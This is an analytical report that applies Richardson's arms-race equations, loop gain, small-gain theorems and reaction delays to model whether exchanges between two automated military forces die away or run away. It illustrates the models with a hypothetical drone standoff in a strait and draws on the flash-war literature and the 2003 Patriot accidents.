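# Feedback models of two automated forces that respond to each other

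## Two automated forces that react to each other

Many weapons and cyber defences can act against an opponent without waiting for a person's approval. When two opposing forces both use such systems, each side responds to what the other does, creating a feedback loop that neither side designed. Feedback models describe this loop with a few quantities, such as how strongly and how quickly each side responds, and use them to calculate whether an exchange dies away or grows. The mathematics predates these weapons and comes from early studies of arms races and from control engineering. People now apply it to automated forces because they worry that two such forces could turn a crisis into a war before anyone on either side understood what had started it.

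In a hypothetical case, two states, A and B, keep networks of armed drones on patrol a few kilometres apart, on opposite sides of a narrow strait, during a political crisis. Four of A's drones turn sharply towards B to avoid a civilian helicopter. B's software matches the turn to its stored signs of an attack run, switches on its fire-control radars and sends six interceptors forward. A's sensors detect the radar and the six approaching aircraft. Both are on A's own list of attack signs, so A's network starts jamming and sends eight more drones to meet the interceptors. B's network loses contact with two interceptors because of the jamming, counts them as shot down, and opens fire. By then, perhaps fifteen seconds after the first turn, A's original four drones have already turned back, but this doesn't stop the escalation because each network is now responding to the other's responses.

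All of this could happen without a machine breaking. B's software misread the turn and then the lost contacts, but every other step followed a rule that a competent designer might have written.

### Feedback, automated responses and delay

Feedback means that the result of an action affects the next action. A microphone near its own loudspeaker is a familiar example. At low volume, each pass through the amplifier returns a weaker sound, and a cough fades. At a high enough volume, each pass returns a stronger sound, and the same cough through the same equipment grows into a howl that long outlasts it. Similarly, runaway between two forces is growth in both sides' activity that sustains itself after the first cause has gone.

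An automated response is an action that a system takes against the other side by a preset or learned rule, without a human deciding on that action. Navies have long used such responses. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that US warships carry as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. Its crew can set it to find and engage incoming missiles by itself, because the ship could be lost in the seconds spent waiting for approval. Some land systems go further and fire automatically at the source of incoming fire. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) observes that this practice blurs the line between defence and offence. It also matters for feedback, because firing back at the launcher gives the other side much more to respond to than destroying a missile in flight does.

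A response can be effectively automated even when a human has to approve it. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The battery needed human approval to fire, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the launch, and the aircraft's crew died. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, by Paul Scharre (Center for a New American Security, February 2016), describes this as automation bias, meaning uncritical trust in a machine's output. In a feedback model, an operator who approves whatever the system proposes mainly delays the response by a few seconds.

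The second Patriot accident, nine days later, comes closer to the hypothetical strait because a false reading led directly to an automated shot. Electromagnetic interference probably caused a battery to report an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator, who did not know or had forgotten that the system was in auto-fire mode, set it to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, and it launched at once. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Neither accident created a feedback loop, because the aircraft were friendly and no opposing system fired back.

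How much a human can do once two automated forces start reacting to each other depends on two delays. Reaction time is the delay between one side's act and the other side's automated response. Supervisory delay, T, is the time a human or political authority needs to notice an exchange and act on it. Altmann and Sauer put communication delays at up to a few seconds and human deliberation at a few minutes, while the control software of opposing swarms would have to react within a split second. For example, if each side takes one second to respond and T is three minutes, each side responds ninety times before anyone intervenes.

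During the Cold War, officers had more time to check an alarm before acting on it. Altmann and Sauer recall that bombers and cruise missiles took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took between 10 and 30 minutes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet system reported the launch of five US missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had only minutes to decide, but that was enough, whereas an officer in his position in the strait would have had fifteen seconds.

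### Why the pair is the object to model

A's engineers know how their network will respond when six interceptors approach, but not how B's network will respond in return, which B has good reason to keep secret. They can test their system against targets, simulations and their best guess at B's rules, and it may pass every time, but these tests don't include B's actual rules. A's rule may be mild while B's is aggressive, and whether a disturbance grows depends on the two together. Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations express this combined effect as a single number, the loop gain.

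According to Leys, a commander on side A cannot predict with certainty when side A's own weapons might fire the first shot, partly because learned strategies can be alien to people. He cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose games against itself baffled expert players. He adds that practice may not solve the problem. A perfectly predictable system is an easy target for a more adaptable enemy, so militaries will want to keep some unpredictability. Each side also keeps replacing its systems, so lessons from one encounter may not apply to the next generation.

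Opposed interests also set this problem apart from ordinary industrial safety. Everyone who works at a nuclear power station wants it to run safely. In Scharre's account, an adversary adds incomplete information, a faster pace, unanticipated interactions between the two sides' systems, and deliberate hacking and deception. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" holds that complex systems will eventually fail in unforeseen ways, and that when their parts are tightly coupled, one failure causes another before an operator can step in. Two automated forces with a reaction time far below T fit that description well, except that no single operator has authority over both.

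### Where the flash-war hypothesis comes from

In a 2004 article in *Security Dialogue*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote that the very fast action and reaction of autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". In a footnote to *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), the political scientist Frank Sauer credited Altmann with being the first to describe the general idea.

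That sentence is about a commander's incentive to strike first if waiting is dangerous, and a person may still make the decision. A year later, Altmann (2005) described a separate mechanism in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*. Opponents of roughly equal technical ability have autonomous systems facing each other at close range. Hostilities could start if one side mistakes a movement for an attack or its warning system makes an error. Nervous commanders would have programmed their equipment to act fast, and Altmann feared "unintended action-reaction cycles" between the two systems of warning and attack. Nobody has to decide to attack in such a cycle. Feedback models address this second mechanism and have much less to offer on the first. Altmann expected people to try to keep tight control of a situation before fighting began.

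Altmann and Sauer developed the scenario in *Speed Kills* (2016) and then at length in a 2017 article in *Survival*. Two swarms operate close together in a severe crisis. A coordinated attack by one could destroy the other within seconds, the flight time of a missile, so the software must evade or shoot before it loses its weapons. Sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could set off a "counter-attack" against nothing. The two sides could not rehearse the encounter beforehand. Altmann and Sauer concluded that the interaction of fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable and could turn a crisis into a war or escalate a war already under way.

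They accepted that escalation need not follow under all conditions and that the mechanism does not operate when only one side has such weapons. But they wrote that when both sides have them, the weapons would "certainly" add to the risk, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. In 2017 they described autonomous weapons as not yet operational, so they had no encounter between two such swarms to study. They relied instead on Cold War false alarms and on civilian cases, including the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 and an out-of-print textbook that two sellers' pricing programs drove to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. These cases show that automated rules can drive each other to absurd results, but not how often armed ones would do so.

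Scharre centred his argument on a comparison with financial markets. His 2016 report already used automated stock trading as an example of autonomous systems interacting in a competitive setting. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crashes" in which trading programs send prices tumbling within minutes. Scharre also noted that regulators installed circuit breakers, which take a stock offline when its price moves too fast, while battlefields have no such safeguard. Altmann and Sauer had similarly argued that a stock exchange can enforce common rules on everyone who trades there, whereas international politics has no equivalent authority.

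Military writers soon adopted the phrase. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, opened an article in the journal *PRISM* with an imagined flash war between the United States and China that ends in a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story is fiction, not evidence, but it sensibly widens the hypothesis, because leaders who act on fast automated advice can also pass a disturbance along.

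These arguments were not backed by measurements. Nobody in this group estimated how large a typical response would be, how short reaction times would have to become, or how often a false alarm would set off a chain of responses. Leys acknowledged the lack of historical data and defended educated guesses as less risky than waiting for the technology to mature. The hypothesis also depends on design choices that remain open. Altmann and Sauer report an opposing view that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could delay returning fire. A force built on that principle would respond later and perhaps less, so the encounter in the strait might end with the first six interceptors flying home.

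### Years and seconds

Discussions of autonomous weapons often conflate two feedback loops that have the same structure but run at very different speeds. In the acquisition race, a state buys weapons, its rival buys more in response, and the first state buys again, on a timescale of budget years. In the operational exchange, existing forces fire on each other, jam each other or intrude on each other's networks, on a timescale of seconds or less. Altmann and Sauer distinguish the two using the Cold War terms arms-race instability and crisis instability.

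Acquisition races and operational exchanges are easy to confuse, partly because Richardson wrote his equations for arms races and later writers can apply them to almost any pair of rivals. But a result about one is weak evidence about the other. Two states can race for decades without fighting, while two forces with fixed inventories can escalate out of control within a minute. Parliaments, inspectors and treaty negotiators have time to act during an acquisition race, but almost the only restraints that matter during an operational exchange are those already in the software when it starts. In the NATO paper *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) simulated thirty years of acquisition by two invented nations and left out military engagements. They found an arms race, defined as a rise in defence spending of more than 50% over five years,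 in about 40% of 5,000 runs.

The two loops are connected because what states buy determines how fast and how strongly their forces can respond. Altmann and Sauer point to missiles with several independently targetable warheads as a product of the Cold War arms race that made crises more dangerous. But an exchange lasts seconds, so a model of it can treat the inventories as fixed.

### What the models vary

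The digital-rights group EFF argued in a 2018 white paper that interactions between deployed military AI systems would be "impossible to model". That is probably right if modelling means forecasting which drone fires at which target and when. Feedback models are coarser. They reduce each side to an activity level, such as its engagements per minute, and describe how that level changes when the other side's level changes. The outcome then depends mostly on a few quantities, each of which affected events in the strait.

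The first factor is the size of each response relative to the act that provoked it. B answered four drones with six interceptors, and A answered those six with eight drones, so the incident grew. If B had sent two interceptors and A had answered with one drone, it would have shrunk with each step. Reaction time determines how quickly the steps follow one another and how many fit into the supervisory delay. Sensing noise is error in a side's sensor reports about the other side, including false alarms. It caused both the misread turn and B's mistaken count of two lost interceptors. A threshold is the smallest provocation that triggers a response. If B's rule had ignored groups of fewer than five aircraft, the turn would have triggered nothing. A ceiling is the largest response a side will or can make, set either by its designers or by the number of drones it has available.

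## Richardson's equations and the loop gain

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a British physicist and a Quaker who became known for his mathematical work on weather and turbulence. He began to write the causes of war as equations while serving in the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War. He published a first version in 1919, and *Lewis F. Richardson's mathematical theory of war* (Rapoport, 1957) reports that he developed the theory over some thirty years. It reached a wide audience only in 1960, when *Arms and Insecurity* was published after his death. At about the time Richardson started, the engineer Frederick Lanchester was using a similar pair of equations to study battles. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) traces two traditions back to these men, one of modeling wars to win them and the other to stop them.

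Richardson did not tie his two variables to one kind of measurement, so they could stand for military budgets, numbers of warships or even hostility. Smith considers this both the model's strength and its weakness, because people can apply it almost anywhere but must show each time that the variables and coefficients mean something. In this report, the variables are the activity levels of two automated forces over seconds or minutes.

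### The equations term by term

Let x be A's activity level and y be B's, both in engagements per minute. Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the rate at which A's activity is changing. The term ky raises this rate in proportion to B's activity, and k is A's reaction coefficient. If k is 0.8 per second and B is carrying out ten engagements per minute, this term adds eight engagements per minute to A's activity every second.

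The term ax reduces A's activity, x, at a rate proportional to x, where a is A's decay coefficient. Richardson attributed this decay to the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences. If a is 1 per second and nothing provokes A, its activity falls by 63% each second.

The constant g is a push that doesn't depend on either side's activity. Richardson called g and h grievances. For a drone network, g could come from a standing order to probe the other side's patrol line whatever B does. It can also be negative. *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability* (Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova, 2025) interprets a negative value as good will between countries. In software, it would be a built-in bias against acting.

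B's equation has the same form, with l as its reaction coefficient, b as its decay coefficient and h as its constant push.

### Where the two reaction lines cross

If B holds its activity steady, A's activity changes until the upward and downward terms cancel, at x = (k/a)y + g/a. The fraction k/a is A's response ratio, the amount of activity A eventually adds for each unit of B's. With k = 0.8 and a = 1, A settles at eight engagements for every ten of B's, plus g. Similarly, if A holds its activity steady, B's settles at y = (l/b)x + h/b.

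Each of these conditions is a straight line on a graph with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis. B's line has slope l/b and A's has slope a/k. If g and h are both positive and neither side is active yet, both activity levels begin to rise. The point (x, y) moves up and to the right through the region between the lines, where both levels always increase.

If A's line is steeper than B's, the two lines meet and the exchange settles at the crossing. If A's line is shallower, the lines spread apart and both levels rise without limit. Lines with equal slopes are parallel and never meet either. The exchange therefore settles when a/k is greater than l/b, or equivalently when kl is less than ab. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) describes this condition as the product of the two sides' "self-restraint"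 exceeding the product of their "mutual fear".

Solving the two line equations together gives the levels at the crossing:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

In one example, a = b = 1 per second and k = l = 0.8 per second, and each side receives a steady provocation that would sustain one engagement per minute if the other side never reacted (g = h = 1). The first formula gives x = y = 1.8/0.36 = 5 engagements per minute, so the two sides' reactions amplify the provocation fivefold. If only A is provoked, A settles at about 2.8 engagements per minute and B, which is not itself provoked, at about 2.2.

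Smith warns against confusing the stability of these equations with strategic stability. The exchange in the example is stable in the mathematical sense because it settles at five engagements a minute, but fighting at that rate could be a small war.

### How fast a disturbance grows or fades

The graph shows whether an exchange settles, but not how quickly. To find the speed, measure each side's activity from the crossing point, call these deviations X and Y, and look for a solution in which both change at the same exponential rate p. The constants g and h drop out, leaving (p + a)X = kY and (p + b)Y = lX. Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling XY gives:

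(p + a)(p + b) = kl

This quadratic has two real solutions, which mathematicians call the eigenvalues of the system:

p = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

The solution with the minus sign is always negative, so that part of any disturbance fades, and the larger solution determines the outcome. The left side of the quadratic equation equals ab at p = 0 and increases with p from there. If kl is greater than ab, the larger solution is therefore positive and the disturbance grows. If kl is less than ab, both solutions are negative and the disturbance fades. This is the same condition that came from the crossing lines.

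With a = b = 1 and k = l, the larger solution is k − 1. At k = l = 0.8 it is −0.2 per second, so a disturbance shared by both sides halves about every 3.5 seconds. If either side were left alone, its activity would halve every 0.7 seconds. The reactions therefore make a disturbance last five times as long, which is the same factor by which they amplify a steady provocation.

At k = l = 1.2 the growth rate is +0.2 per second, so activity doubles every 3.5 seconds and grows about 163,000-fold in a minute. Even with g and h at zero, any activity on either side will start this growth, which then needs no further cause to continue. Two real forces would run out of drones long before the minute was over, so the 163,000 figure indicates how quickly the loop escalates and does not predict the number of engagements.

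Richardson looked for exponential growth of this kind in the budgets of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his figures, in which the combined defence spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. Richardson assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients and plotted the yearly increase against the total. The four points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 per year, and the line reached zero growth at about £195 million. Spending exceeded that level by £4 million in 1909, and the excess roughly doubled every year to £94 million in 1913.

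The fit is striking, but it is based on four data points. Smith also notes that spending can grow exponentially for purely internal reasons, such as pressure from a country's own arms industry. Later arms data gave the model much less support.

Good will does not necessarily prevent a runaway. With k = l = 1.2 as before and a built-in restraint of g = h = −0.2 on both sides, the lines cross at one engagement per minute on each side, but the crossing is unstable. If both sides start at 0.9, the exchange dies out within twelve seconds. If both start at 1.1, activity reaches 2 in the same time and keeps growing. Richardson suspected that people often misread such cases, and wrote that much of what they blame as aggressive intention (g in his notation) "is really only defensiveness" (k).

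### The loop gain

Dividing the condition kl < ab by ab turns it into a statement about the two response ratios:

R = (k/a)(l/b) < 1

R, the loop gain, measures how much of a disturbance comes back after one round trip through both sides. The table shows its effect when a = b = 1 per second and the two sides are identical. The third column assumes that each side's own provocation would sustain one engagement per minute.

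| k = l | Loop gain R | Settled level on each side | Growth rate p (per second) | Shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 | halves in 1.4 s |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 5 | −0.2 | halves in 3.5 s |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 20 | −0.05 | halves in 14 s |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | none | 0 | persists |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | none | +0.2 | doubles in 3.5 s |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | none | +0.5 | doubles in 1.4 s |

As R approaches 1 from below, the exchange becomes much larger and lasts much longer. A pair with k = l = 0.95 is stable, but a minor steady provocation still leads to twenty engagements per minute on each side. Two identical sides that answer exactly in kind, a rule many people would consider moderate, are on the boundary of stability.

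The loop gain, R, has no units, which is useful because opposing forces usually act on each other in different ways. If A jams and B launches interceptors, A's response ratio is an amount of jamming per interceptor and B's is a number of interceptors per amount of jamming. Changing the unit for jamming changes both ratios, but the changes cancel when the ratios are multiplied to get R. People may disagree about whether one side's response is "proportionate" because they weigh jamming against launches differently, but R is the same whatever scale they use.

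R does not depend on speed either. If engineers on both sides make their systems ten times faster, so that k, a, l and b all increase tenfold, R stays the same and p increases tenfold. A stable pair then settles sooner, but a pair with R = 1.44 doubles its activity every 0.35 seconds instead of every 3.5, which leaves even less chance of stopping it within the supervisory delay.

### The same rule turn by turn

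Many exchanges look more like a sequence of moves than a smooth flow. In the strait, B's response ratio was 1.5 and A's was 1.33. Their product is 2, which matches A's second move of eight drones, twice the size of its first.

In general, if A starts with an act of size 1, B returns l/b, A returns R, B returns R times l/b, and A returns R². A's acts add up to a geometric series:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1

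If both response ratios are 0.8 and A starts with an act of size 1, A's acts add up to 2.8 and B's to 2.2, for a total of 5. If both ratios are 1.2, each of A's acts is 1.44 times its previous one, so the series has no finite sum. After ten round trips, A's latest act is 38 times its first.

The same response ratio applies to both separate moves and continuous activity. If g = 0 and A is inactive at the start and end of an episode, A's activity has no net change over the episode. Integrating A's equation then shows that k times B's total activity equals a times A's total activity. A's total response is therefore k/a times B's total, whether B acted in one burst or several. When R is below 1, this makes the series an exact summary of the equations.

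### When one side overreacts

Stability depends on the product of the two response ratios, R, so one side can overreact while the pair remains stable. Suppose A's response ratio is 0.5 and B's is 1.8, in a common unit. If A sends ten drones, B answers with eighteen, A with nine, B with about sixteen and A with about eight. B always sends more drones than A just sent, but the exchange slowly shrinks because R is 0.9, just below 1. With a = b = 1, a disturbance halves every 13.5 seconds, and A's moves add up to ten times the first one.

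If each side returns 5% more than it receives, the loop gain is 1.10, so the exchange grows, even though neither side looks aggressive beside a force that returns 1.8 for 1. An inspector who examined one force at a time might pass both of these and reject B in the first pair.

The outcome also depends on what each side reacts to. Richardson considered a variant in which each country responds to the difference between the other's arms and its own, which he regarded as rivalry rather than fear. A's reaction term is then K(y − x), where K is its reaction coefficient to the gap, and its response ratio is K/(K + a), which is below 1 however large K is. With K = 1.2 and a = 1 on both sides, the ratio is 0.55 and R is 0.30, whereas the same coefficient applied to the opponent's full activity gave a runaway.

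Richardson rejected this variant as an inadequate description of nations because it could never produce an arms race, and arms races do occur. A programmer could still write such a rule for an automated force. The force would need a trustworthy count of the other side's activity in the same unit as its own, which is hard to get in a jammed environment.

### A side that backs down

So far k and l have been positive. A network that withdraws when the other side presses has a negative k, because A does less as B does more. If l is still positive, kl is negative and cannot exceed ab, so the pair is stable however strongly each side reacts.

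With a = b = 1, k = −1.2 and l = 1.2, the eigenvalues are complex, with real part −1. Activity may swing up and down, but the swings fade at the same rate as one side's activity would if left alone. When B advances, A pulls back, which gives B less to react to, so B's activity falls. This holds as long as both react promptly, because a long enough delay can make the swings grow.

If both sides back down, kl is positive again and can exceed ab, which makes the system unstable in a different way. With k = l = −1.2, any small advantage grows at 0.2 per second because the side that is ahead drives the other back and can then do more. One side ends up inactive, and the other settles at the level its own constant push sustains. This might be a serious defeat for the side that withdrew, but it is not a runaway, because the two activity levels never rise together.

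### Three sides

Adding a third force can destabilise an exchange even if every pair in it is stable. Richardson knew this about nations. Suppose three networks each have a decay coefficient of 1 per second and react to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.6 per second. Any two of them alone have R = 0.36, and a disturbance shared between them fades at 0.4 per second. With all three active, each network reacts to two others. If all three are at level x, each one's activity changes at 0.6x + 0.6x − x = 0.2x per second. Activity therefore doubles every 3.5 seconds, the same rate as in the two-sided runaway.

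For identical networks that all react to one another, k must be below a divided by the number of opponents each network faces. With a = 1, the limit is 0.5 for three networks and 0.25 for five. If k is above the group's limit but below a, tests between pairs would not reveal the problem, because each pair would settle.

*Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) gives the stability condition for any number of sides with different coefficients. The exchange is stable if and only if each side can be assigned a positive weight so that every side's weighted decay coefficient exceeds the weighted sum of the reactions it provokes in the others. For two sides, this reduces to kl < ab.

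Lowering any of the reaction coefficients between sides therefore cannot destabilise a stable exchange. Richardson described an alliance as two countries ceasing to react to each other's arms. By Šiljak's result, such an alliance helps, provided outsiders don't respond by reacting more strongly to the allies. In the example, if two of the three networks stop reacting to each other, the growth rate falls from +0.2 to −0.15 per second and the runaway disappears.

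### Systems that are not linear

Richardson's equations are linear, so when B's activity doubles, A's reaction to it also doubles. Software is seldom so regular. It may choose among several tactics, respond differently at night or switch rules when it loses a data link. The small-gain theorem, a result in control theory that dates back to the 1960s, addresses such cases. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, sought conditions under which a feedback system stays bounded, without assuming that its parts are linear or behave the same way at all times.

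The theorem requires one number for each side, its gain, which is the largest ratio of output to input for any input. If each side is stable by itself and the product of the two gains, R, is below 1, the whole loop is stable. The reasoning is much the same as in the geometric series. A disturbance returns from its first round trip at no more than R times its original size and from its second at no more than R² times, so the total has a limit. For a side that follows Richardson's equation with a positive k, the gain is k/a.

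The product rule needs only upper bounds, so it can be used when nobody can write down either side's equation. Suppose that A's learned tactics return between 0.2 and 0.6 units for each unit received, depending on circumstances that its engineers don't fully understand, and that B's never return more than 1.5. The product cannot exceed 0.9, so the pair is stable whatever happens inside the two programs. A still needs a reliable upper bound for B, but B would reveal far less by sharing a bound than by sharing its rules.

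A single gain can be too crude if a system reacts strongly to small provocations and weakly to large ones. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, replaced the number with a function that gives the largest response to an input of each size. They require that a disturbance passed through both functions come out smaller, by a certain margin. If this holds only for disturbances above some size, large ones still shrink, but the exchange may continue indefinitely at a low level. Two such drone networks could harass each other all night without the incident spreading.

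The small-gain theorem proves stability when the product of the gains is below 1, but a product above 1 doesn't prove a runaway. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) point out that the theorem therefore leaves many loops undecided. For example, when one side backs down, with k = −1.2 and l = 1.2, the sizes of the responses multiply to 1.44, yet the exchange fades. The theorem can't establish this because it uses only the size of each response, not its direction.

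A designer who doesn't know the opponent's rule may not be able to exploit this. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* shows that, with a modified measure of gain, the condition is both necessary and sufficient for stability against certain whole classes of unknown disturbance. A is in a similar position if it knows only how strongly B might respond. Some possible versions of B would be harmless even with a product above 1, but A can't ensure that it faces one of them.

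### Rules that do not stop to think

Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think", a remark Smith finds enigmatic. Faria and Martynyuk quote a similar statement by Richardson, that men are guided by fixed traditions and by instincts "which are mechanical". Political scientists have treated this lack of deliberation as a limitation. Fearon notes that in Richardson's models "states react automatically", with no choices about how much to arm or whether to attack. The field later turned to game theory partly to include such choices.

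This limitation is an accurate description of two automated forces, since nobody chose anything during the fifteen seconds in the strait. Engineers can also measure their own system's coefficients, which no one can do for a cabinet. They can feed the system simulated activity at a steady level and record where its response settles to obtain k/a, then remove the input and time the decay to obtain a. A software rule will usually stay the same for the minute that an exchange lasts, whereas governments change their minds and their members over the years of an arms race.

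Smith reports that the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type in 1975 from optimal strategies in a nuclear war. Even careful designers can work out in advance that reacting in proportion to the other side's activity serves them best, and then build a machine that does so automatically.

The decay term fits less well. Richardson's "fatigue" was a country's exhaustion under the cost of arms, which has no equivalent in a fire-control computer. Smith lists two other readings of a and b, bureaucratic inertia and the speed at which a country adjusts its arms towards a desired level. The second suits software best. A's equation can be rewritten as dx/dt = a(x* − x), where x* = (k/a)y + g/a is the level that A's program currently aims for. The response ratio is then a design choice about how strongly to respond, and a sets how fast the system reaches that level and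 stands down again.

On this reading, decay exists only if someone has programmed it. Suppose B's network goes to a higher state of alert whenever it is provoked and stays there until an officer resets it. Its decay coefficient b is then zero during the exchange, so kl exceeds ab for any positive k and l. Even with both reaction coefficients as low as 0.1 and a still at 1, activity grows, although it takes 70 seconds to double. Šiljak's condition likewise requires each side, however many there are, to have some "expense and fatigue" of its own. Running out of ammunition does not provide this decay in these equations, because it depends on how much a side has already fired, whereas the decay term depends on the side's current activity.

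A second difficulty is that the equations make each side respond to the other's level of activity, while many automated rules respond to events. B's software reacted when A's drones turned. If those four drones had then circled at the same distance for an hour, a rule triggered by the turn would have done nothing more, but in Richardson's equation their continued activity would have kept adding to B's response. The difference matters less in a large exchange, where hundreds of events per minute behave much like a continuous level. The average number of responses to each event then takes the place of the response ratio. When an incident begins with four drones and one misread turn, there are too few events to rely on an average, and whether the first few trigger a response depends partly on chance.

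## Reaction time and delay

Altmann, Sauer and Scharre all make speed central to the flash-war argument. Speed enters Richardson's equations in two ways. The sizes of k, l, a and b determine how fast each force changes its activity once it starts to respond. The reaction time is the delay before the response starts, while sensors collect data, links transmit it and software selects a response. A force can be quick in one respect and slow in the other. For example, a missile battery might take ten seconds to classify a target and then fire all its missiles within one second.

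### The same exchange at two speeds

Suppose that officers on both sides pass every order by radio, with a = b = 0.001 per second and k = l = 0.0012 per second. Without provocation from the other side, either side's activity halves in about 12 minutes. R is 1.44, so the exchange runs away, but activity takes 58 minutes to double. Both sides then hand the same rules to software that works 1,000 times faster. All four coefficients rise 1,000-fold, which gives the earlier runaway pair with a = 1 and k = 1.2. As in the tenfold speed-up, R stays the same and p rises with the coefficients, here from 0.0002 to 0.2 per second.

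Both pairs pass through the same levels in the same order, but going from one engagement per minute to 1,000 takes the slow pair 9.6 hours and the fast pair 35 seconds. This difference matters because activity multiplies by e^(pT) during the supervisory delay T. If T is three minutes, the slow pair's activity rises by 4% before anyone acts. The fast pair's activity would multiply by about 4 × 10¹⁵ if neither side ran out of weapons.

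Speeding up every coefficient together therefore doesn't cause a runaway. It decides how much of one happens before a person can step in.

### When only the reaction is late

Now suppose that each side learns of the other's activity τ seconds late but always knows its own:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by + h

Here y(t − τ) is B's activity τ seconds ago. When activity is steady, an old reading is as good as a current one, so the delay leaves the settled levels, the response ratios and R unchanged. The growth rate does change. In a disturbance that grows at rate p, a reading τ seconds old is too small by a factor of e^(−pτ). This happens once on each side, so the equation for p becomes:

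(p + a)(p + b) = kl e^(−2pτ)

At p = 0, the left side is ab and the right side is kl. As p increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they are equal at a positive p only if kl is greater than ab.

Delay can also produce swings, for which p is a complex number whose real part is the growth rate. If that real part is zero or positive, the absolute value of p + a is at least a, and that of p + b is at least b. The left side then has an absolute value of at least ab, while the right side's is at most kl. When kl is less than ab, no such p exists and every swing fades. The stability condition therefore stays kl < ab however long the delay is.

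Control theorists know this as a property of positive systems, whose variables never become negative if they start at zero or above. *Sign properties of Metzler matrices with applications* (2015) states that a linear positive system is stable for any set of constant delays if and only if it is stable without them. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2014) extended this to delays that change over time and differ from link to link. The delays must have an upper limit, but it doesn't have to be known. This is useful here because jamming could lengthen a link's delay during an exchange.

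The theorem by Feyzmahdavian and colleagues also covers some non-linear responses. A stronger provocation must never bring a weaker response, and with a decay term like Richardson's, doubling the provocation must at most double the response. A response that flattens out at high levels meets these conditions, but a rule that ignores everything below a threshold does not, because a small increase in provocation can raise its response from zero to a positive level. Most power-control algorithms in wireless networks belong to the class they describe, so engineers already rely on automated systems that react to each other over unreliable links.

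Delay makes a pair run away or settle more slowly, but it doesn't change which of the two happens. The table shows this for two equal pairs with a = b = 1 per second, one that runs away and one that settles.

| Reaction delay on each side | Growth rate, k = l = 1.2 | Doubling time | Growth rate, k = l = 0.8 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +0.2 per second | 3.5 s | −0.2 per second | 3.5 s |
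| 1 s | +0.093 per second | 7.4 s | −0.108 per second | 6.4 s |
| 10 s | +0.017 per second | 42 s | −0.020 per second | 34 s |

These numbers arise because each side multiplies a disturbance by k/a in about τ + 1/a seconds, so p is roughly ln(k/a)/(τ + 1/a). For k = 1.2 and a ten-second delay, that is 0.182/11, or 0.017 per second. The slower fading in the last two columns is a drawback, since an incident that would have halved in 3.5 seconds now takes half a minute to do so. *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems* (2014) gives general bounds on how far delays can slow the decay of positive systems.

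For a runaway pair, though, the delay slows growth greatly. Over a supervisory delay of three minutes, activity would grow by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁵ with no reaction delay, 19 million with a delay of one second and about 20 with a delay of ten seconds. Only the sum of the two sides' delays enters the equation for p. If A waits twenty seconds and B doesn't wait, the growth rate is the same as when each waits ten, so one side can slow the exchange by itself if its designers accept the wait.

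The guarantee doesn't cover every pair that is stable without delay. In the earlier example of one side backing down, with k = −1.2 and l = 1.2, the sizes of the two responses multiply to more than 1, so the argument above doesn't rule out growing swings. *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) gives a formula for this case, which puts the limit at a delay of 1.5 seconds on each side. Beyond that, A withdraws from an advance that B has already abandoned and moves forward again just as B returns. The swings grow, and each takes nearly ten seconds.

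### When restraint is late too

Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, made a different assumption. In Faria and Martynyuk's account, Hill was perhaps the first to add a time lag to Richardson's equations, and the lag applied to both terms:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ) + h

Each side now also restrains itself according to its own activity τ seconds ago, and this small change to the equations removes the guarantee. Faria and Martynyuk prove that, if kl is less than ab, the exchange settles if and only if τ is below a critical delay:

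τ_c = π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

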